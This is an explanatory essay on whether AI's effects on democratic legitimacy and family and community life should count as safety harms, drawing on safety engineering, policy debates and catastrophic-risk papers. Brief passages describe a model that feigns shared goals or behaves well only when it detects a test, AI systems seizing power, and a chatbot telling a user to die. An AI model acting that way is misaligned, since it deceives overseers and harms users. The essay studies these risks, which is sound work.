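# Whether AI's effects on democratic legitimacy, family and community life count as safety harms

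## What safety, harm and risk mean, and how the dispute arose

AI safety is the work of preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People in the field disagree about what counts as "harm". Some use the word only for injury, death and large-scale catastrophe. Others include damage to democratic legitimacy, meaning the standing of a government that draws its power from its citizens and answers to them. They may also include damage to family and community life, meaning people's close relationships, their care for one another, and their ties to neighbours, associations and local institutions.

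Someone can hold the narrow view and still think that AI seriously damages elections or friendships. The disagreement is over whether such damage belongs to safety or to another field, such as ethics or social policy. Much of the vocabulary comes from engineering, where "safety" had a settled procedure and a fairly settled list of harms long before anyone applied the term to chatbots.

### How safety engineering works

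Safety engineers try to work out how a system could hurt someone before it does, then change the system until the danger is tolerable. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines their basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the hazard, whether the hazardous event happens, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A wet floor in a locked, empty building is a hazard, but it carries almost no risk because nobody is there to slip on it.

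Under these definitions, safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe product still carries some risk. ISO/IEC advise standards writers to avoid using "safety" as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise that there is no danger.

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) lays out the procedure in eight steps. A programme documents its approach, identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, lists possible remedies, applies them, checks that they worked, obtains formal acceptance of the risk that remains, and keeps managing that risk until the system's disposal. The assessment step uses two scales. Severity runs from Negligible up to Catastrophic, a category for death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.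 Probability runs from Improbable up to Frequent. Each pairing gives a risk level:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

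Suppose a driverless forklift in an army depot could crush a worker's foot. The injury would be a permanent partial disability, so its severity is Critical. If engineers expect such an accident sometime in the vehicle's life, the probability is Occasional and the risk is Serious. The engineers then fit a sensor that stops the forklift when someone steps in front of it, and tests show that a collision is now unlikely but still possible. The probability falls to Remote and the risk to Medium. The severity stays Critical because a collision would do the same damage.

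The Department of Defense ranks remedies by how well they work, with designing the hazard out first and signs, training and protective equipment last. Before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, an authorised official has to accept the remaining risk. If that risk is Serious or High, a user representative must also agree. In the forklift example, the sensor makes the user representative's agreement unnecessary.

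No table can settle how much risk is too much. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes them. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), HSE explains that society tolerates a risk when it is willing to live with it for some benefit and is confident that someone is controlling it properly, even if some people would have reservations about taking it. For most purposes, both words can mean a level of risk that those entitled to decide are willing to tolerate. HSE's distinction still matters, because the people who bear a risk may have had no part in the decision.

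British practice sorts risks into three regions. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers industrial sites with major accident hazards, calls them unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and, between the two, tolerable only if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that, under this test, whoever is responsible for a risk may stop reducing it when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Some safety researchers reject the idea of a tolerable probability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on past industrial disasters to criticize AI research, argues that the goal is to eliminate losses in every foreseen state of the system and its surroundings.

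Many safety engineers also insist that safety is a property of a whole system, never of a single component. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this view to AI, where the system includes the model, the software that runs it, the interface, and the people who operate it, use it or are subject to its decisions. This widens the range of causes that engineers must examine, but does not by itself widen the range of harms. For example, a bad staffing rota may explain why a hospital's AI tool contributed to a patient's death, but the death is still a physical harm. Dobbe goes further and counts protecting democratic institutions as one of the aims of AI safety.

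### Why physical harm came first

The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) defined safety as freedom from conditions that could cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to or loss of equipment or property. By the 1993 edition, the definition also covered damage to the environment.

Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, give several reasons for the focus on physical harm. Almost everyone agrees that injuries and explosions are bad, so a regulator can act against them without taking a political side. Physical damage is also easier to see and count, and people ordinarily think of safety largely in terms of bodily health. Earlier machines also had limited reach. When system safety spread through the nuclear and aviation industries between the 1950s and the 1980s, most systems followed fixed rules, did one job and had few connections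 to other systems. Analysts considered mental strain, but mainly as a cause of physical accidents, as when a crowded cockpit display slows a pilot's reactions. Fearnley and colleagues want psychological harm, meaning emotional or mental suffering or distress, to count in its own right.

The addition of the environment shows that the list can grow, but it is a limited precedent for adding democracy or family life, because pollution is still physical damage that instruments can detect. Other parts of safety engineering offer better precedents. Leveson (2019), in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, defines an accident as any undesired and unplanned event that results in a loss, and counts failed missions and damage to a business as losses. The handbook for STPA, a method of hazard analysis, defines a loss as involving "something of value to stakeholders", as quoted in guidance from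 the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source software organisation. Analysts could list the loss of a fair election without changing that definition, though they would still have to work out what endangers fair elections.

HSE also considered institutions, using the term "societal concerns" for hazards that could have repercussions for Parliament or the government if something went wrong. Its examples were nuclear power, railways and genetically modified organisms. After such an event, the public may lose trust in the company responsible, the regulator and the government, even if the protections were very good. But HSE treated this loss of trust as a result of failing to protect people's health and safety. It did not propose regulating products solely because they reduced citizens' trust in government.

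### Harm to one person, harm that adds up, and harm to institutions

Arguments about AI need a broader sense of harm than the engineers' list, which would make the narrow side right by definition. A workable definition is a setback to the interests of a person or group, compared with a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can determine whether something counts as a harm. For example, a voter who gets a muddled answer from a chatbot is worse off than if she had read the official voting guide, but perhaps better off than if she had read nothing.

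The simplest case is harm to an individual. Fearnley and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Gemini chatbot a true-or-false question about American households and received a tirade that called the user a burden on society and ended by telling the user to die. An investigator can identify both the output and the person who read it.

Aggregate harm arises from many acts together, each of which may be harmless alone. Suppose a town council can read 500 letters a week about planning proposals and usually receives 300. AI makes drafting so easy that 5,000 residents write in the same week. Every letter is honest and polite, but 4,500 go unread. Residents who would have written without AI could previously be sure that the council would read their letters. If it now picks letters at random, each has a one in ten chance of being read. Someone who examined any single letter, or the AI's help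 with it, would find nothing wrong.

Systemic harm is damage to a social structure or institution that goes beyond the injuries of particular people. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, gave the example of widespread misinformation eroding democratic institutions. The council's trouble would become systemic if residents, including those who had never used AI, decided that consultations were pointless and stopped taking part. "Aggregate" describes how a harm comes about, while "systemic" describes what it damages, so a single forged announcement on election day might do systemic harm without any aggregation. Fearnley and colleagues tie systemic harm closely to injustice, drawing on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of unjust structures that keep themselves going. That account fits discrimination well, but it is less suited to a court too overloaded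 with AI-written filings to function, where the institution suffers although nobody has built an unjust structure.

"Societal effect" means any change, good or bad, in how institutions or families work.

### Two research communities and one word

Two groups of researchers came to AI with different ideas of harm. The first formed around concerns about accidents and catastrophe from advanced systems. Its interest in control goes back to problems that control theorists posed in the mid-twentieth century. A 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues set much of the group's early technical agenda, focusing on harmful behaviour that designers did not intend. Others in the group defined its subject as the survival of humanity.

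Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report how the researcher Shazeda Ahmed described this community at Stanford in November 2023. Ahmed stressed its close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The community sustains itself through online forums and career advice, forecasting, research at AI companies and nonprofits, and, to a lesser extent, prize competitions. One forum, where moderators allow only experts to contribute, serves many of the functions of an academic journal.

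The second community works on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. It came out of algorithmic bias research, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its members mostly study harm that is already happening, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers, and tend to trace it to inequalities that AI reflects and amplifies.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, warn that both descriptions are close to caricature and that many researchers fit neither. They find that the two groups do differ on how likely an AI system is to escape human control, and that this difference drives many of the others. The groups also agree on a lot, including that AI should be regulated and that technology companies may not take responsibility seriously.

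The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Researchers from the second community replied that the letter focused on speculative dangers and overlooked harm the industry was already causing. Part of the argument was about the word "safety". In Bristow and colleagues' version of the objection, reserving the word for human extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety issue for the people it misidentifies.

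Later in 2023 Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, whose stated concerns included AI's influence on democracy, and hosted an international AI Safety Summit. A discussion paper for the summit listed societal harms alongside misuse and loss of control. The Ada Lovelace Institute urged the government to define safety broadly. In *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that making advanced AI safe also meant dealing with risks to human rights, social justice and democracy. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared the trend to asking America's workplace safety agency to police discrimination and look after laid-off workers.

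Resentment over resources was also part of the dispute. Bristow and colleagues record a belief in the second community that work on extinction draws money and official attention away from present harms, though some in the first community deny any such imbalance. The two communities were never completely divided, however. At the Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used a result from technical AI safety to argue for wider participation. The result shows that when a system optimises a proxy covering only some of the things a person cares about, then under mild assumptions the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad for that person, because the system improves what it measures by sacrificing what it does not. Hadfield-Menell extended this to the case where each unmeasured thing matters to a different person. The people whom the designers left out then miss the benefits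 and also end up worse off than before. Listeners objected that the proof treats the things people value as independent, which they may not be in real systems.

### What changes once an effect counts as a safety harm

Calling an effect a safety harm has practical consequences, most directly for testing before release. Developers of the most capable AI models have begun to adopt the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given setting. In a sample case by Feakins and colleagues, the top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The case lists two hazards under that claim: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' goals. Developers need evidence on each listed hazard from development, deployment and the period afterwards, but they need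 none on hazards left off the list. An influential framework by Joshua Clymer and colleagues sets the threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, which a chatbot that made a million people somewhat lonelier might never meet.

The list also determines what can stop a release. Under the US military procedure, nobody may be exposed to a known hazard until an official has accepted the risk, so a refusal keeps the system out of use. But the severity scale covers only injury and illness, environmental damage and financial loss. An official who feared that a system would weaken public trust in elections would have no category for that harm unless the department formally approved a tailored scale. AI companies have comparable thresholds, but Feakins and colleagues describe these as responses to voluntary commitments. Where no law applies, the decision to block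 a release rests largely with the company planning it.

The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that results in death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. If mishap reports from the field show that a risk is higher than anyone thought, an official must decide again whether to accept it. An event with none of those results is not a mishap, so reports of it don't enter this process. Any duty to report AI incidents will have the same gap if its definition of an incident excludes societal effects.

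The "safety" label affects funding and staffing less mechanically. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's borders shape what its researchers read, whom they work with, and whom politicians invite as experts. They would count all research aimed at reducing harm from AI as safety research. The effect of a field's borders grows as journals, funders and university departments form around them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that useful work may go unfunded and unheard because it carries the wrong label, though they do not claim that a definition hurts anyone directly.

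Excluding an effect from safety matters less when another body is responsible for it. Albergotti's comparison works because other bodies handle workplace discrimination under American law, so the safety agency does not have to. It is harder to name an authority that could demand a test or delay a release because of an AI system's effect on how citizens regard their parliament, or how teenagers get on with their parents. Someone also has to decide which harms to list, and Dobbe complains that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, the work of 96 experts, does not explain how its risks were chosen or whether the list is complete.

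## Arguments for counting societal effects as safety harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI systems. They call this view the Safety Conception. The size and kind of harm make no difference, so a study of chatbots that mislead voters counts as safety research just as much as a study of chatbots that might help someone make a pathogen.

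### A definition that rests on harm alone

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare their definition with two narrower ones. Under what they call the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Under the Engineering Conception, research counts only if it uses the methods of safety engineering. They think many researchers would agree with the broad definition if asked, but that the field is treated more narrowly in practice. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, opens with a broad definition and then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

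They choose between the three definitions by two criteria. A definition should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and it should help reduce the harm that AI causes.

Typical AI safety projects range from philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would tend to seek power to software that spots unusual inputs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that only the aim of preventing harm connects them. The Catastrophic Conception does not easily account for the software, because most technical work involves experiments on existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. The Engineering Conception leaves out the philosophical work. A definition broader than their own would include projects unrelated to harm, and they doubt that anything would unite all the projects it covered.

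They add that small and large harms often share a cause. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they were trained on. This is a good reason to study bad outputs of all sizes together, but it applies less to aggregate harm. A filter that blocks bomb-making instructions doesn't help a town council with 4,500 unread letters, because each letter is polite and honest.

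Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities that aim to reduce harm. In the first, funders rank projects by how much harm of any kind they expect each one to prevent, and politicians consult whoever knows most about preventing it. The second works the same way but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering methods. Both restrictions rule out some useful projects and experts, so the first community should prevent more harm.

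Restricting safety to catastrophic harms causes other problems. Researchers can test their ideas much more easily on existing systems, but if they have to justify this work by its value in preventing future catastrophes, they must also argue that its lessons will carry over to future systems. The people most willing to argue this already hold the narrow view, so the requirement works as gatekeeping. A narrow definition may also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

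Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a broad AI safety field would not have to neglect catastrophes. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority, they say, but would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it does not.

This argument assumes that people rank projects well. If the budget stays the same and nobody makes mistakes, choosing from a longer list cannot give a worse result than choosing from a shorter one. Suppose a funder can afford either an election project that would certainly prevent 10 units of harm or a pathogen project with a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing 20,000 units. The pathogen project is better, with an expected value of 20. But if reviewers wrongly put its chance at 1 in 4,000, they will value it at 5 and fund the election project, whereas a field that considered only catastrophes would have funded the pathogen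 project. If 1 in 4,000 is the true figure, the narrower field makes the mistake, because it funds a project worth 5 instead of one worth 10. Nobody can measure such chances well, so the result depends on the size and direction of the reviewers' errors.

Limited expertise makes such errors likely. Someone who can judge a method for inspecting a neural network may be unable to judge a study of volunteering in small towns. Attention and political capital are also limited. A parliamentary committee with time for four witnesses cannot hear from experts on every harm, and a minister who can get one AI bill through this year has to choose its subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reason from imagined communities rather than studying how real funders or committees choose. Critics of the broad definition go further and argue that it would overload the field.

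Some of the practical changes they propose don't need perfect ranking. They want the same journals and conferences to publish work on social and catastrophic harms, AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe. A funder could consider such projects and still reserve part of its budget for catastrophic risks, though it would no longer be ranking purely by merit.

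The definition covers only harms, so it also leaves open which societal effects qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include distortions of the democratic process, but they say that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm. None of their examples comes from family life or friendship. Someone who wants to include those would still have to show that AI sets back people's interests there.

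### Who sets the agenda for safety

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson were concerned more with who was gaining influence than with definitions. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), they observed that companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models. Lazar and Nelson argued that AI safety's mainly technical agenda could not answer critical questions. *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, describes these as questions about how to hold AI companies accountable and govern a technology that could transform society. Lazar and Nelson concluded that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions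 around it, could limit the dangers. Data & Society summarizes this approach as taking account of wider effects on society and of the values of many different groups.

The British taskforce's plans gave some support to the case for counting societal effects as safety harms. According to a blog post from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the taskforce announced in its first progress report an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security, called technical evaluations "critical", and promised to hire technical experts quickly. People with those backgrounds are more likely to notice that a model can write malicious code than that it is changing how a housing office treats its tenants.

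But drawing on more kinds of expertise does not by itself mean counting more kinds of harm. To stop someone from making a weapon with AI's help, a government may need to understand laboratories, suppliers and the habits of regulators, yet it could still count only deaths as harms. Dobbe's case for treating safety as a property of whole systems likewise does not by itself expand the list of harms that count.

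Lazar and Nelson's argument needs a further, political premise to count harms to rights and democracy as safety harms. The premise is that when a government spends public money on making AI "safe", the public may be entitled to protection for its rights and democracy as well as its health. This is most persuasive where the government has no other policy on AI, because anything outside "safety" then gets no protection. It is weaker where courts, equality bodies and electoral commissions can already act.

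Rights are also hard to fit into the engineers' procedure. Applied to voting, Britain's ALARP test might allow an election office to turn away a few eligible citizens because the cost of fixing its software would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Many people would say the right to vote exists to prevent that sort of trade-off. Treating rights violations as safety harms therefore means either changing how safety engineers decide what is acceptable or accepting trade-offs that defenders of rights usually reject.

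Politicians took up the broad usage. On 1 November 2023 the US vice president, Kamala Harris, spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk" and included threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) noted that many people had applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but was wary because the speech still firmly anchored policymaking to "safe AI".

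### Safety rules need institutions that work

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, argues that AI safety researchers should care about democracy for the sake of their own goals. If AI weakens public agreement and the enforcement of rules, society becomes less able to respond to more dangerous systems later, because regulators cannot make AI safe if nobody obeys them. Technical safety work also needs functioning institutions to decide what "safe" means and to hold developers to it. The draft describes seven ways AI could damage these institutions.

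Suppose a regulator wants to make developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons, and the law requires a public consultation first. Hundreds of thousands of AI-written responses arrive, the staff spend a year reading them, and developers release several untested models in the meantime. Together, the responses put the public in greater danger by delaying the testing requirement, even though no single response did any harm.

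Damage to the regulator could matter to safety only through the harms it makes more likely, without being a safety harm itself. Fire inspectors care about a broken smoke alarm because it makes burns more likely, and they measure its importance by how much more likely. Similarly, if developers attempt ten dangerous releases in a decade, and a healthy regulator would stop nine but an overwhelmed one stops only seven, two extra releases get through. On this reasoning, the safety harm from weakening the regulator is whatever damage those two releases do. If citizens lost all faith in the regulator but developers went on obeying it, there would be no safety harm.

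An unelected government that its citizens had never authorised could also provide everything that enforcement requires, if it inspected AI laboratories strictly and punished offenders. So the need for enforcement is an argument for effective institutions, and for democratic ones only where democracy makes them more effective.

The point about deciding what "safe" means involves legitimacy more directly. If an acceptable risk is one that those entitled to decide will tolerate, somebody has to be entitled to decide. A government without legitimacy could announce that a risk was acceptable, but that would not settle the matter for the people who bear the risk. However, this only makes legitimacy a condition for judging safety properly. A loss of legitimacy would leave a system's safety unsettled, but would not show that the system had hurt anyone.

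Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues value democratic institutions for their own sake. They define the risks they discuss as risks to collective self-determination, meaning a society's capacity to form shared judgements about its problems and act on them through accountable institutions. If people have an interest in governing themselves, losing that capacity harms them, whether or not it also leads to the release of a dangerous model. This argument would hold even if AI safety did not need regulators.

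Another reason in the draft for safety researchers to pay attention is that some of the damage may come from their own methods. Training models to give answers that people rate as helpful can also make them too ready to agree with users. Filters that remove offensive or risky answers can narrow the range of ideas a model will express. In ordinary safety engineering, whoever adds a safeguard has to check it for new hazards. By the same standard, people who train models to be safe should be responsible for the political side effects of that training. This argument would not cover every societal effect. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think some arise from the cheap mass production of text and would persist however well developers trained their models.

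These arguments give little support for counting effects on family and community life as safety harms. A regulator can do its work in a country where people rarely see their neighbours. Isolation might make citizens less able to discuss common problems, but then only the damage to public debate would count as a safety harm, not the isolation itself.

### How small harms could lead to catastrophe

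Someone who accepts only catastrophes as safety harms may still have to count societal effects, if enough of them together could cause a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" route, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, with an "accumulative" route. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

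Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public discussion, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments cannot restore order because people no longer believe what they hear, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

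AI disruptions can do damage that looks too small to be dangerous in any single year but adds up until a country can't handle an emergency. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units of capacity for handling emergencies and a major blackout takes 60. Each year AI disruptions destroy 10 units and institutions rebuild 2, for a net loss of 8. After five years the country has 60 units left and can just cope with a blackout. After six years it has 52, and the same blackout would overwhelm it.

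Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, but argues that today's world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how a local problem can disrupt economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that a society could never recover from one.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) explains in more detail how the capacity to respond might shrink. In this model, AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact so that the total is much worse than their sum, and the total causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. For example, inequality can breed unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as when COVID-19 left British health services with little spare capacity at its peaks. Wealthy people can buy protection from many harms, so those with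 the most power to act may have the least reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

Bales sees three ways AI's societal effects could end in catastrophe. Power could become concentrated in very few hands. People could hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals who do. Or AI systems could seize power, which would be easier in a society too divided to notice the danger or organise against it. So even someone worried only about an AI takeover has some reason to care about disinformation and inequality.

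Bales argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to explore, and compares the exercise to NASA asking how a space mission might fail. The paper therefore leaves out AI's benefits and any interactions that reduce harm, such as a dramatic accident that leads to better regulation. Bales also notes that disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes a catastrophe that could happen without a blackout or other final shock. People steer governments and economies partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the paper argues that their influence comes mostly from being needed. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers, who then spend their wages as customers. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed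 near 60% for over a century. If AI takes over the work, governments and companies lose much of their reason to care what people want. States funded by oil give some idea of the result, since they rely less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

This process could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner, and elections could continue throughout it while having less and less effect. Remedies can also backfire. A government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income may prevent poverty, but its citizens would then rely on the state for income when it no longer needs them.

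Kulveit and colleagues make democratic legitimacy more central than Kasirzadeh or Bales do. In gradual disempowerment, the catastrophe is people's permanent loss of influence, even if they remain comfortable, whereas in the 2040 scenario lost trust matters because it helps cause a collapse.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the protest, conflict and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse the process. In the blackout example, the outcome depends on the rate of repair. If voters noticed the damage and made their institutions rebuild 10 units a year, the country would stay at 100.

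The objection is partly fair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but expects society's capacity to correct itself to shrink as damage accumulates. To explain why people would not notice and resist, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The disagreement is over whether resistance would be strong and fast enough, and Kasirzadeh leaves simulations that might help settle it to future work. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since it includes major social conflict over AI, possibly before the most advanced systems arrive.

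If gradual loss of control is a real risk, testing individual models will not be enough to prevent it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this risk as unintentional and caused by many agents. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after release, by controlling how society adopts AI and supporting people's basic needs.

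### Societal effects that never become catastrophic

An argument from catastrophe covers only the societal effects that make catastrophe more likely. Suppose AI-generated scandals destroy trust in one country's parliament for fifteen years, until reforms restore it. A generation of citizens is worse off, but humanity's long-term prospects are unchanged. The same is true if a town loses its newspaper, a fake recording decides a local election, or attendance at public meetings falls and stays low without leading to anything worse. Kasirzadeh grants in a footnote that not all social risks have existential implications.

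Most harm to family and community life falls into this group. Bales's list of harms, which is not meant to be complete, ranges from cyberattacks to unemployment but omits close relationships. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, personal ties suffer mainly because fake messages leave people unsure whom they are hearing from. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to addressing such harm by describing a future in which AI systems serve as romantic partners, advisers and therapists. They call this outcome "not obviously bad in and of itself", but worry that people would become less able to steer their own culture.

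A longer chain could connect loneliness to a collapse. Lonely people might be easier to manipulate, manipulated voters might choose worse governments, and worse governments might handle a crisis badly. Each link would need evidence, and loneliness would still count only for its effect on governments. If companion chatbots left ten million people lonelier for a decade without changing the odds of a collapse, an assessor who relied on this argument alone would record no harm. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, the assessor could record the loneliness as a harm after showing that those people were worse off than they would have been without the chatbots.

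## Arguments for a narrower definition of safety

Fearnley and colleagues propose a compromise between the engineers' list of harms and a definition that covers harm of any kind. They would add psychological harm to physical harm, but nothing else. They would leave systemic harm, including the erosion of democratic norms, to AI ethics, though they do not regard it as unimportant. They treat safety as one part of ethics, so an AI system could be safe and still be wrong to use.

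### Adding psychological harm and stopping there

Fearnley and colleagues count even passing frustration or sadness as psychological harm, along with mental illness that AI causes or makes worse. They reject a stricter test, such as a medical diagnosis, because it would not reflect what users actually experience. An annoying chatbot is not automatically unsafe under this definition, because the risk may still be acceptable.

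Some of their examples involve dangerous output. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave chatbots prompts containing phrases such as "thinspiration", and 23% of the prompts produced content that promoted eating disorders. The testers chose prompts likely to produce harmful content, so the figure does not show how often ordinary users see it. Other examples involve manipulation, as when a system learns what holds someone's attention and exploits it. Burnout among clinicians is a less obvious case. Dora, an automated assistant, holds telephone consultations with patients of Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner.

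Social media law provides the precedent for a narrower definition of safety. Legislatures responded to studies linking social media to depression, disordered eating and distress, especially among the young, and to the fact that existing rules dealt mainly with static websites. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". It also bans sending a message one knows to be false, without a reasonable excuse, with the intent to cause its likely audience non-trivial harm of either kind, and makes doing so an offence. Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep children under 16 off social media.

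These laws show that a legislature can treat psychological harm as a safety matter. They give less support for limiting safety to physical and psychological harm, because a parliament that wrote "physical or psychological" into a law about online content was not deciding whether damage to elections could ever be a safety harm.

A definition of safety that stops at distress also makes some odd distinctions in family and civic life. Under it, a teenager who gives up friends for a companion chatbot has suffered a safety harm if miserable but not if feeling fine, although even then the parents and friends left behind may have suffered one. A forged video harms voters it upsets but not those it only fools. Fearnley and colleagues mention badly designed systems that denied care to vulnerable families, and reasonably suppose that the families suffered. But a family that never learned why its application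 failed might feel no distress about the system's mistake, and would still go without care.

To show that existing methods can handle psychological harm, they use a bow-tie diagram, which puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Their example is a chatbot that produces toxic output:

| Part of the diagram | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | Developers do not monitor the system enough |
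| Preventive control | More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad output |
| Event | The chatbot produces toxic output |
| Reactive control | Limits on how much a user can interact with the chatbot |
| Consequence | Minor or major psychological harm |

More detailed versions add the conditions that could make a control fail, and further controls to deal with those conditions.

The diagram is more useful with numbers, because they let the developer see what each control contributes. Suppose that a chatbot produces toxic output in 100 conversations a month and that a quarter of the users who see it, or 25 people, suffer serious distress. Better testing prevents 80 of the 100 outputs, and limits on long sessions cut the share of users who suffer serious distress from a quarter to a tenth. With both controls, 2 people are seriously distressed. With testing alone there would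 be 5, and with the limits alone 10.

An analyst could draw the same diagram for the town council that received 5,000 letters in a week. Its central event might be that residents stop answering consultations. The causes would include the ease of drafting letters with AI, a small council staff, and residents' existing opinion of the council. Most of the controls, such as hiring more readers, would be up to the council rather than the AI developer. Drawing the diagram would take an afternoon, but finding the numbers for it would be much harder, because nobody could easily tell how much of the decline in responses came from AI.

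### Whether anyone can test for systemic harm

Fearnley and colleagues think the difficulty is more than a shortage of data. Systemic harms are often indirect and slow, and they depend on political decisions, culture and the economy as well as on the AI system. In support, they cite a 2024 paper on AI speech generators, in which Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang argue that such risks can't be identified directly from a model's outputs and are therefore, in a sense, "non-testable".

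This is right about tests of outputs, as the council's honest and polite letters show. But testing outputs is only one method, and it also misses some of the harms that supporters of a narrow definition worry about most. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists several ways that model tests can miss a catastrophic risk. The model might become more capable by using tools released later. Society might be less resilient than expected. Evaluators might overlook a particular route to disaster, and a model that detected a test might behave well only during the test. The paper concludes that such evaluation is necessary but not sufficient.

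If a harm had to be fully testable to count as a safety harm, an AI takeover would not count either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from AI agents that act on their own, so a field that accepted only traditional engineering methods could overlook these harms.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) lists 50 sources of systemic risk drawn from a systematic review of published research, including heavy reliance on AI in finance and healthcare and the widespread use of AI tools for persuasion. Researchers can at least name possible sources of systemic harm, but some of the entries are very general. "Incomplete or biased training data" could contribute to almost any AI failure, and a regulator would still need to know how it leads to damage in a particular institution.

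*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) addresses that gap. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for technologies such as nuclear power, to estimate how likely various chains of events are to end in an accident. The adapted version follows a chain from an AI system's capabilities, through its interactions with other systems and its surroundings, to its effects on society. The paper acknowledges serious difficulties at both ends of the chain, because models are hard to interpret and their effects spread through society in complicated ways.

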